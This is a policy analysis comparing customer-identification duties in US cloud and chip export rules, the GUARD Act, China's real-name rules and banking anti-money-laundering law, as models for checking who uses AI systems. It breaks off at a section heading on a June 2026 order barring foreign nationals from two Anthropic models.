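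| GUARD Act, as introduced | Whoever offers the chatbot | Every account holder, for age only | Government ID or another reliable method | To the person typing |
| China's real-name rules | The company that provides the service | Every registered user | Phone number, identity card number or company code | To the registered user |

### The January 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published its proposal on 29 January 2024, based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and disappearing before investigators could identify them. The order told Commerce to make providers of "infrastructure as a service" verify their foreign customers. This term covers rented processing,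 storage and networks on which customers can run software they choose. Under Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, cloud providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in hacking, and make their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

The proposal defined an account as a formal business relationship to provide these services, in which the provider records the transactions. A customer was any individual or entity that contracted with a provider to create or maintain an account. A beneficial owner was an individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 per cent of it. The contract therefore determined who the customer was. If the software firm in the hospital example rented servers to run its assistant, the firm would be the customer, but the hospital and the doctor would not, because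 neither had an account with the cloud provider.

A provider would first have to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the check would end there. An American company with a foreign beneficial owner would still have to go through the full process, so a foreign-owned front company could not avoid it just by registering in Delaware. It could lie about its owner, though, and the provider would need some way to detect the lie.

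For a foreign customer, the provider would collect a name, address, email address, telephone number, and the means and source of payment. It would also log the internet address, date and time of each access to the account by the customer. The provider could verify the customer's identity with documents, by other means such as a database search, or both. It would set out in a written programme when it would refuse or close an account because verification had failed. The provider would certify the programme to Commerce each year and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

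Foreign resellers would have needed their own customer identification programmes. The American provider would have had to ensure that each reseller had one, give Commerce a copy on request, and stop doing business with a reseller that failed to run it properly. This legally binding flow-down duty would have let officials trace a hacker who rented an American server through a small hosting company abroad, but it ended with the person who rented the server. If that person ran a website or an app, the rule would not have required anyone to identify its users.

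Under the proposal, Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification rules if the provider ran a good enough programme to detect and deter abuse. Monitoring customers' activity could therefore sometimes replace identifying them. This is a useful precedent for AI companies that already monitor prompts, though an exempt company would still be unable to tell the police who was behind a suspicious account.

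Access to a finished model through an API appears to fall outside the proposal. Whether a service counts as infrastructure as a service depends on whether the customer can run software that the provider has not chosen in advance. A company that rents chips can run its own model, whereas a company that sends prompts to a hosted model uses software the provider has already chosen. A cloud provider might therefore have had to identify a foreign customer who rented ten chips but not one who bought access to a frontier model through its marketplace. A service that let customers upload their own models or code would be harder to classify.

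The separate duty to report AI training did not fill this gap. A provider would have had 15 days to tell Commerce about a foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large model with potential for malicious hacking, but would not have had to report a customer for using somebody else's finished model to hack.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the reseller checks. His own Order 13984, which provides a basis for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, stayed in force. The revocation did not relieve cloud providers of any existing duty, because the proposed rule was not binding.

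### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The next rule to require customer checks was an export control, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres opened in South-East Asia to meet this demand. The rule, which calls AI "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order on terminology, is meant to stop these rentals. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

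The main provision requires a supplier to obtain a licence before sending covered chips or servers to certain data centres if it has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of computing capacity to restricted companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, called Country Group D:5 in the export regulations, include China, Russia and Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 of them, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22, so a supplier with a customer in one of the less obvious countries would need to check the official list to be sure.

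The units are Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed. TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-and-add as two, so its TPP is 989.5 times 16, or 15,832. "Aggregate TPP" is the sum for all the chips in a group, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million. The National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips are enough.

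This threshold is low for a company that trains frontier models. Chips with a combined TPP of 12 million can perform at most 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second, so they would need more than four years at full speed to reach the 10^26 operations at which a model counts as frontier under the House of Representatives bill. The rule therefore covers companies doing much smaller training runs, as well as those running finished models for many users. The threshold is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that each customer could have received in a year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide system of chip controls. BIS never enforced that system and has now rescinded it.

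TPP measures speed, so renting 758 H100s for a week gives the same figure as renting them for a year. Under Egan and Heim's running total, a provider would have had weeks or months to finish a check, but under the November rule a data centre operator needs to know who the customer is before handing over the capacity.

A restricted company cannot stay under the limit by dividing its work between buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". These share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they operate as one, and the link can be digital. A Chinese company with 500 H100s in Malaysia and 300 in a linked data centre in Japan would exceed the threshold, with access to about 12.7 million TPP. The answer would be less clear if 500 of the chips went to one Chinese company and 300 to another. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target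 Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule is unclear on whether to combine separate restricted customers.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it. The 2024 proposal, which never took effect, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers like this one, but would still have let providers serve them.

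### Headquarters, parents and owners

The ultimate-parent test prevents a restricted company from avoiding the rule through a subsidiary in a friendly country. If a company in Singapore belongs to a holding company in Dubai, which belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen, the rule treats the Singapore company as restricted. The controls on physical chips already included this test. Holland & Knight (2026) had explained in June that the licence requirement applied to entities with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the restricted countries.

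An ultimate parent is the company at the top of a corporate group, whereas a beneficial owner is a person, who needed only a 25 per cent stake under the 2024 proposal. If a Chinese investor held 30 per cent of an independent company in Singapore and Singaporeans held the rest, the investor would be recorded as a beneficial owner under the 2024 proposal. Under the November rule, the company would probably not be restricted on that ground alone, because a minority shareholder is not ordinarily a parent.

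The investor still matters to the customer check. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries, with no minimum percentage, so the check must uncover more about ownership than the licence test uses. According to the National Law Review, the aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A data centre that learns about the 30 per cent stake could then investigate whether the investor really controls the company.

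Confusing the licence test with the customer checks makes the rule seem broader than it is. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement as covering entities located in, based in, or owned or controlled from the restricted countries. The Federal Register text bases the requirement on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, and mentions ownership and control more generally when it describes the checks. Under that text, a Chinese minority stake in a company is a reason to ask more questions, but does not by itself require a licence.

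Neither test depends on citizenship. An independent Singaporean company is not restricted just because the person who runs it is a Chinese citizen living in Singapore. The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, by contrast, depended on users' nationality.

### What a foreign data centre must know about its users

The rule's summary states that data centres "are required to perform robust due diligence on their customers". The operative text applies this requirement indirectly, through their suppliers. Under a note to the new section of the regulations, a supplier is expected to obtain enough information about the data centre's own KYC checks to show that the supplier had no knowledge of a prohibited use. If the data centre cannot or will not provide that information, that is a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before proceeding, the law presumes that the supplier knew.

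Under export law, a supplier already counts as knowing a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable, so it could not protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. The note goes further by putting a supplier that asks and gets no answer in almost the same position as one that gets a bad answer. Nvidia, for example, would have to find out how a Malaysian data centre checks its customers and be able to show BIS the result. A data centre that keeps no records on its customers may be unable to buy chips.

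The export regulations use "know your customer" more loosely than banking rules do. Their KYC guidance consists largely of warning signs for sellers to look into, with no instruction to copy a passport. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* would have added a warning sign for cloud providers helping to train controlled models for companies based in certain countries. The November rule also requires suppliers that ship without a licence to give recipients a written notice. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the notice must include an instruction to follow the KYC guidance and a warning that a later change to a restricted use will need authorisation.

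The data centre also has a legal duty. If it starts providing restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, the regulations treat this as a transfer of the chips, even though the chips haven't moved, and the owner or operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export. A data centre must therefore keep track of who rents its chips even when it needs no more of them and has no supplier asking about its customers.

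How far a data centre must look beyond its direct customers depends on what those customers do. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the preamble covers an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to one. If an Australian AI company rented 800 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Chinese car maker, the data centre would be providing computing power for the car maker and would need a licence, even though the Australian company's ownership raises no concern. The data centre could find this out only by asking the Australian company about its clients.

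The rule comes closest to covering API access in its wording about providing models. The Australian company might use the same 800 chips to run a finished model for 5,000 business customers, including the car maker. It would then clearly be providing a model to a restricted company, but it is much less clear whether the data centre should count all 800 chips, because they are all available to serve the car maker, or only the tiny share that handles the car maker's requests. Counting all the chips would make one restricted customer among thousands enough to require a licence, while counting only that share would exclude most API customers.

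For a typical foreign data centre, the rule requires information on who owns or controls each customer, whether any customer trains or provides models for restricted companies, how much capacity reaches those companies, and whether any of this has changed. It does not require identifying the people who type prompts into a customer's app, such as the doctor in the hospital example or the lone user of the coding app. "End user" in the law-firm summaries usually means a company that rents computing power remotely.

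The rule gives little detail on the evidence a data centre must obtain. The 2024 proposal listed fields to fill in, whereas the November text requires information "sufficient" to verify compliance. A cautious data centre will probably ask for ownership charts, registry extracts and signed statements about use. The law firm Katten recommends screening beneficial owners, banning resale to restricted companies, and adding contractual rights to audit and suspend customers, though the rule does not specifically require these steps. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that customers may in turn have to amend their terms with their own customers. In practice, many of the checks would depend on duties passed down through these contracts.

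This leaves a large gap, as the front company example shows. If the front company rents 1,000 H100s abroad and the weapons maker that owns it is headquartered in a restricted country, a proper ownership check should reveal the owner. If it buys access to a finished model instead, no data centre will normally check who owns it. A data centre might ask the API provider whether it serves restricted companies, but the provider can answer accurately only if it has itself checked who owns its customers.

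### Existing contracts and the five added countries

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. An application still under review by then will not be enough. BIS will judge applications case by case. The provision does not define a "significant volume" of computing power, although WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the bureau probably means the 12 million threshold. It warns that data centres without a licence may "face future export restrictions", but the immediate penalty is also unclear.

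An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", such as the software a shop or social network uses to rank products and posts. The system must do nothing else, and the exception excludes anything that generates new content, such as product descriptions. The supplier has to report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it carried out. Katten found an inconsistency, since the preamble suggests that operators serving these systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence. A data centre serving a Chinese online retailer can't safely rely on the exception until BIS clarifies this.

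The rule also requires a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the data centre plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion to restricted buyers unusually high there. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the goods and the parties. An American cloud company can therefore equip its data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. It must still follow the separate rule on renting capacity to restricted companies, which does not exempt American operators.

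Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations that need a licence, with an exception for preapproved entities. The Federal Register text names five countries, and the Emirates is not one of them. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, which probably explains the difference. The shorter list in most summaries may therefore be incomplete for a company shipping to the Emirates.

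The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used ownership and customer checks in other chip rules. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, changed how it reviews certain chip exports to China. The policy requires the company receiving the chips to run KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. This makes a Chinese buyer responsible for screening people who want to use its machines, so American officials depend on the honesty of a company they have few means of inspecting.

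### Doubts about the bureau's authority

For years BIS had taken the opposite view, that renting out computing capacity was not an export and so fell outside its regulations. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider sends its customer no goods, software or technology. A customer in China who logged in to a server in Singapore, for example, received only the results of the work.

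The November rule tries to reconcile this with the new restrictions by regulating the chip's destination and use. WilmerHale doubts that this fully solves the problem, because the rule also seems to regulate the service of providing computing power, including by companies outside the United States. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export-control powers to remote access through cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law and will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends. A company challenging the rule could ask why the bureau wanted a new statute if it already had the power.

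The bureau also says that a 2023 provision already required a licence for chips going to a data centre where a restricted company was the buyer or used more than half of the computing power remotely. That older test has no 12 million TPP threshold. A Chinese company using 250 of the 400 H100s in a data centre would have less than 4 million TPP but more than half the capacity, so the supplier would have needed a licence. The bureau encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review treats the claim as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. Companies that read the advisory opinions in good faith have a strong argument that they had no fair warning.

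Officials were apparently divided over the rule too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed. If so, the officials who must decide on licences and answer companies' questions may not be the ones who wanted the rule.

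### Age checks under the GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would apply its checks to end users. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in October 2025 to keep children away from AI companions, chatbots designed to simulate friendship or romance. As introduced, the bill would require anyone who offers an AI chatbot to people in the United States to limit access to account holders and verify each one's age. Operators would have to freeze existing accounts until they had verified the holders' ages.

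The bill would require operators to check a user's government identification or use another commercially reasonable method that reliably tells adults from minors. Ticking a box or typing in a date of birth would not be enough, and operators could not treat a user as verified just because that user shared a device or internet address with a verified adult. Operators could hire another company to do the checks but would remain liable for mistakes. The bill would also limit how much age data they could collect and how long they could keep it.

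The duty would fall on the company that offers the chatbot to the public. If the coding app's chatbot met the bill's definition, the app's maker would have to check the lone user, who would pass because he is an adult. The maker would learn nothing about what he intended to do and might not learn his name.

Proving age means showing that a person is over or under a certain limit, not who the person is. Software can estimate age from a selfie without identifying the person. When the estimate is too close to 18, the operator can ask for a document and keep only a note that the user is an adult. That note would not be enough for a sanctions check, which requires a name.

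An identity document normally proves age too, so a company that already checks passports could use them to comply with an age rule. But an age estimate will not help a company recognise someone it has banned, find out where a user lives, or give the police a name after a crime.

The privacy costs of the two checks can nevertheless be similar if an operator uses passports to prove age and keeps the images.

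### China's real-name rules

China comes closest to an end-user rule, though its identity requirement comes from rules other than its best-known AI regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. An April 2023 draft of the measures would have made providers ask users for their real identities, but the final version, in force since August 2023, dropped that sentence. It requires providers to sign service agreements with registered users, and to warn users who break the law, restrict their accounts or end their service.

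China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that offer services for publishing information or sending instant messages to obtain users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who does not provide them. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services, in force since January 2023, apply this requirement to software that generates or alters content, including text and dialogue. Service providers must verify users by mobile phone number, identity card number, the official code of a registered organisation, or a state online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish information through the service.

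This is narrower than a ban on all anonymous use of AI, because the express prohibition concerns publishing. A chatbot that lets users share what it writes clearly comes close to what is prohibited, while the case is less certain for one that shows answers only to the person asking. Companies still have good reason to verify everyone, since they would otherwise have to separate the two kinds of use and defend their decision to a regulator.

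Chinese law also recognises that services have several layers. The generative AI measures count a company that offers its model through an API as a provider, and define users as both organisations and individuals. The deep synthesis rules distinguish the company providing a service from the one supplying the technology behind it, and require the service provider to verify users' identities. In a Chinese version of the hospital chain, the software firm would have to verify its registered users. If the hospital held a single account, its organisation code might be enough, and again only the hospital would know who the doctor was.

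Using phone numbers keeps the system's cost low for AI companies. Chinese telephone companies must already verify the identity of anyone who opens a number, so an AI company can send a code by text message instead of checking an identity card, and the police can ask the telephone company for the user's name. American law does not require a buyer to show identification for every prepaid phone, so the same text message would prove much less in the United States. A comparable American rule would have to create verified identity records as well as require AI companies to check them.

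The method has limits even in China. The lone user would be traceable if he used his own number, but he could buy or borrow a number registered to someone else. The front company could pass the check with a valid organisation code, which does not by itself reveal who owns the company.

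## What banking rules show about checking a customer's customers

Many bank customers look after other people's money. A law firm might keep the deposits of fifty house buyers in one client account, where the bank knows the firm and the firm knows the buyers. Similarly, the marketplace in the hospital example knows the software firm but not the doctor. American rules generally require a bank to identify only whoever opens the account. The exceptions are the most useful part for AI because they show when regulators thought checking the direct customer was not enough.

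### Who counts as a bank's customer

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. In July 2002 the Treasury and the banking regulators proposed that each bank write an identification programme suited to its size, location and business. The current text, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), keeps that flexibility but sets a minimum.

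Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, address, identification number and, for a person, date of birth. It then has a reasonable time to verify these details, using sources such as a passport or a credit agency's records. The bank has to reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, and needs procedures for refusing or closing the account if it can't. It must also compare customers with government lists of suspected terrorists. The bank keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

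FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions* defines a customer as the person or organisation that opens a new account. It excludes federally regulated financial institutions and state-supervised banks, because a regulator already oversees them. An AI law could likewise let an API provider accept a permit instead of repeating the regulator's check. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, one-off services such as cashing a cheque or sending a single wire transfer don't create an account.

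The law firm opened the client account, so the firm is the customer. When the regulators issued the final rule in 2003, they confirmed that a bank does not have to verify the identities of the people who benefit from trust, escrow or similar accounts.

Regulators reached a different answer on some prepaid cards. Under joint guidance from 2016, an employer that pays wages onto cards is the bank's customer if only the employer can add money. If the employee can add money from elsewhere or borrow through the card, the employee becomes the customer, even though the employer arranged everything. The answer depends on how independently the person can use the card. By that reasoning, the doctor would not be the marketplace's customer while she used an assistant that the hospital set up and paid for, but someone who bought a personal subscription through a reseller might be.

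The Federal Reserve and other agencies warn in their guidance that an adequate identification programme will not by itself satisfy a bank's other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity. So the bank still has to notice if the law firm's client account starts receiving large sums unrelated to houses.

### When a bank may rely on someone else's check

A bank can rely on another institution's identity check of a customer they share, but the rule sets three conditions. Relying on the check must be reasonable in the circumstances. The other institution must itself be legally required to run an anti-money-laundering programme and be supervised by a federal regulator. It must also sign a contract promising to carry out the check, and certify every year that its programme is in place.

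A flow-down duty in the hospital chain would meet only some of the banking conditions. The software firm can sign a contract and send an annual certificate, but no regulator inspects its customer checks. The hospital has regulators, but they focus on patient safety and billing. If Congress copied the banking conditions into an AI law, the marketplace couldn't rely on the firm's or the hospital's checks until someone supervised them.

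Banks can also use unregulated businesses as agents. For instance, a car dealer may collect a buyer's identity documents for the bank financing the car, but the bank stays responsible if the dealer does it badly. This arrangement would be easier to set up for AI because it needs no new supervisor. It would also give the API provider a strong reason to audit its deployers, or to stop dealing with those it couldn't afford to audit.

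### Finding the owners of a company

A separate rule, which took effect in 2018, covers the people behind corporate customers. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four requirements for banks, which must identify their customers, identify the beneficial owners of companies, understand what each relationship is for, and monitor it for suspicious transactions. Beneficial owners include everyone who owns 25 per cent or more of the company, plus one person who controls it. A company with five owners, each holding 20 per cent, would have to name only the person in charge.

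National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains that verifying an owner's identity doesn't establish that the person owns the company. A bank may accept the customer's word on ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that claim. The front company from the earlier example could name a hired director's cousin as its sole owner and supply the cousin's genuine passport. An API provider that copied the banking rule could accept the same claim.

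Front companies are also easy to create. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as clients and emailed about 3,700 firms that set up companies, in more than 180 countries. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent didn't ask for any identity documents. International standards already required such firms to establish who their clients were. The experiment tested company-formation firms, so it doesn't give a failure rate for banks, but it shows that a registration certificate may prove little.

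Congress tried to give banks a record to check customers' answers against. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted companies formed in the United States and announced that it would delete the information it held on them, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026). Some foreign companies must still report their foreign owners. Banks had hoped to use the database for their own checks, according to Sanneh's *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (2026), but it now lists no owner for a front company formed in Delaware.

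A FinCEN order of 13 February 2026 also ended banks' duty to check a company's owners again each time it opened another account, as NCUA's *FinCEN Order Amends Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) explains for credit unions. Institutions must still check owners when a company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on earlier answers, and when their own risk procedures require it.

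In November FinCEN proposed making its February relaxation of the customer due diligence rule permanent. Banks could get ownership information from a third party but would still need the customer to certify it, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026). They could also ask about an owner's immigration status if there were signs of risk, which the law firm warns could expose them to discrimination claims. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, so the existing rule, as relaxed, still applies.

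Even a correct ownership check can go out of date quickly. FinCEN cut the Huione Group off from the American financial system in October 2025 for laundering at least $4 billion. Successor companies then tried to get around the ban, and FinCEN took further action in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). An AI company trying to keep out the weapons maker's new firms would not have the Treasury's powers.

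### One payment through a correspondent bank

A correspondent account is an account that one bank holds for another, often so that the second bank can make payments in a country where it has no branch. Suppose a furniture maker in Ghana buys a saw for $40,000 from a manufacturer in Ohio. The furniture maker tells its bank in Accra to pay. That bank has no American branch, but it keeps dollars in an account at a bank in New York. The New York bank takes $40,000 from the account and sends it to the manufacturer's bank in Ohio.

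| In the payment | In the hospital example | Who mainly checks this party in the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant | The doctor | The furniture maker, as her employer |
| The furniture maker | The hospital | The Accra bank |
| The Accra bank | The software firm | The New York bank |
| The New York bank | The cloud marketplace | American bank regulators |
| The Ohio manufacturer | Nobody | The Ohio bank |

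The model's developer has no close counterpart in the payment.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, does not require the New York bank to run checks on the Accra bank's customers, according to its October 2016 guidance on correspondent banking. The New York bank has to learn about the Accra bank's business, reputation and supervision, assess its controls, and have senior managers approve the relationship. It then monitors the payments. If one looks odd, it should ask the Accra bank about that payment and, if necessary, about the customer who made it. American regulators had taken much the same position in a joint statement that August.

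When the Accra bank's customers can use the New York account directly, for example by writing cheques on it, FATF says the New York bank must also satisfy itself that the Accra bank has checked those customers and can supply their details on request. An AI reseller that gave each of its customers a personal key to the developer's API would be in a similar position. American rules also require extra checks on some riskier foreign banks, including finding out whether other banks are using the account through them. A cloud provider whose reseller has resellers of its own faces the same problem.

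The New York bank does learn the furniture maker's name. International standards require cross-border payments to include details of the sender and recipient, and American banks must pass on such details with transfers of $3,000 or more. The New York bank can therefore search sanctions lists for the furniture maker without asking it for documents. In the hospital chain, a request that reaches the marketplace under the software firm's key does not have to include the hospital's name. Requiring a customer label on each request would give the marketplace something to screen, and would intrude on privacy much less than collecting doctors' passports. The marketplace would still have to rely on the software firm to label requests accurately.

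In 2020, FinCEN proposed collecting more of this information by lowering the threshold to $250 for transfers that cross the US border, but it withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

Regulators sometimes make banks look beyond their direct customers for a particular danger. A FinCEN proposal in the Federal Register would require banks to take special care that correspondent accounts don't process payments involving certain named gambling businesses. Banks would have to watch for those names but wouldn't have to identify everyone else who used the accounts. This is close to a tiered rule, although named businesses are much easier to search for than dangerous capabilities.

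### Stablecoins and the limits of an end-user check

Regulators recently considered and rejected a rule for stablecoins that is the nearest thing to an end-user rule in recent financial regulation. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Many issuers sell mainly to a few large exchanges, which pass the tokens on to many more people. The issuer is roughly like a model's developer, and the exchanges resemble deployers.

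In June 2026, FinCEN and four other agencies proposed customer identification rules for stablecoin issuers. Under the Federal Register's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), an issuer would check those who deal with it directly. Someone who only held its tokens or sent them to someone else would not be its customer, but a holder who came to the issuer to exchange tokens for dollars could then become one. The agencies judged that checking every holder would be "nearly impossible" and could cripple the industry, though they asked for comments on that judgement.

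The comparison with stablecoins is imperfect because an end-user rule would be more feasible for hosted AI models, though still expensive and intrusive. Stablecoins can pass between strangers without the issuer collecting the information it would need to identify them. A hosted model has to process every prompt, so the AI company could refuse to answer until somebody had identified the user.

The agencies also rejected lighter checks based only on an issuer's size, because criminals could choose the smaller issuers. An AI law that exempted small deployers would have the same problem, particularly if they offered the same frontier model as the large ones. The proposal would, however, let issuers accept privacy-protecting digital credentials if that suited the risk.

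### What the checks cost and what they catch

Estimates of the cost of anti-money-laundering rules vary widely, mainly because they count different things. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 11 banks in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). Their direct costs of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. These costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest.

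The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). They reported spending $2.4 billion in a year, an average of about $126 million each, on complying with these rules and with sanctions. A survey commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, put the annual cost of all financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion. Both organisations have an interest in high estimates. GAO's figures are the most careful of the three, but they cover only 11 selected banks and can't support a national total.

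Investigators could regularly find something helpful in banks' reports even if most of the reports went unused. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the banks that kept track said that a median of 4 per cent of their suspicious activity reports led to questions from law enforcement. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72 per cent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These figures can both be right because the first is a share of the millions of reports banks file each year, while the second is a share of investigators.

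This makes Cato's comparison of reports with tax investigations less damning, but it doesn't show that the system is worth its cost. An investigator who used a report might have solved the case without it. These surveys also don't separate the value of knowing a customer's name from the value of monitoring the account, and an AI regulator would most need to know how much each contributes.

Estimates of the effect on crime are bleaker. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money Laundering* (2020), calculated that the worldwide system affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times what it recovers. Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so the percentage is very uncertain. Money recovered is also a poor measure of deterrence, since it leaves out crimes that people abandoned because they couldn't get an account. FinCEN seems to accept that banks do too much paperwork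 for too little result. Its proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (Federal Register, April 2026), would place more weight on whether a bank's programme works.

### Banks that drop whole groups of customers

A bank that earns little from a customer and fears a large fine may decide that it is safest to close the account. When banks do this to a whole class of customers without looking at each one, regulators call it de-risking. It has affected money-transfer companies, charities working in war zones, and banks in poor countries.

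In *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), GAO estimated from a survey that 80 per cent of banks in the region along the Mexican border, give or take 11 percentage points, had limited or refused accounts for customers considered high risk because those customers attracted closer oversight. A bank that closes an account after finding suspicious payments is doing what the law intends. But refusing an honest business because of its category is a harm caused by the system, and it can push the business towards companies that check less.

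Correspondent banking has also shrunk. *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (2020), by Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar, used payment-network data and found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20 per cent between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments rose. Countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money tended to lose more. This pattern fits de-risking, but banks were also merging and leaving unprofitable markets. The Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking named profitability as a primary factor. The effects of compliance rules and profitability are hard to separate, because each additional check makes a small customer less profitable.

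FATF issued its 2016 guidance partly because some banks believed that regulators expected them to know their customers' customers, and were leaving countries where they couldn't. The mere fear of an end-user rule may therefore have deprived honest people of access to banking. An API provider that faced penalties for the conduct of users it had never met could well drop small software firms, foreign universities or independent security researchers first.

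### Where prompts differ from payments

Each payment leaves a standard record of its amount, date, sender and recipient, so banks can write fairly precise rules for spotting suspicious activity. Several cash deposits of $9,500 in one week suggest that somebody is avoiding the $10,000 reporting limit, and money that leaves an account within minutes of arriving is also worth checking. Prompts have no such fields, and the security tester and ransomware gang in Cato's example could send identical prompts.

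An AI company does have one advantage over a bank, since it can often read the whole conversation. The New York bank sees only $40,000 and perhaps an invoice number, not the saw. A user who explains his plan to a chatbot reveals more than a bank transfer would, but this helps mainly with careless users.

A payment also has a second party. The Ohio bank has checked the manufacturer, so an investigator can trace the payment from either end. A model's answer goes back to the person who asked for it, and the future victim of a ransomware attack is not part of that exchange.

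Banks can sometimes undo the damage from fraud. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which has worked with police and foreign governments since 2015, has helped intercept nearly $2 billion stolen from 5,790 victims of online fraud. The banking rule can let a customer open an account before verification is complete, because the bank can limit or freeze the account in the meantime. But nobody can take back a model's explanation of how to exploit a software flaw, so an AI company that allowed the same delay for a dangerous capability might finish its check after the user already had what he wanted.

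## The June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from two models

No American statute makes AI companies identify everyone who uses their models, so there is little direct evidence of how an end-user rule would work. The nearest thing to a trial came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department restored access for a list of named organisations. The episode is a rough natural experiment because the order restricted access by each person's nationality, while the later clearance went by the name of the organisation.

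### From the order to the return of access

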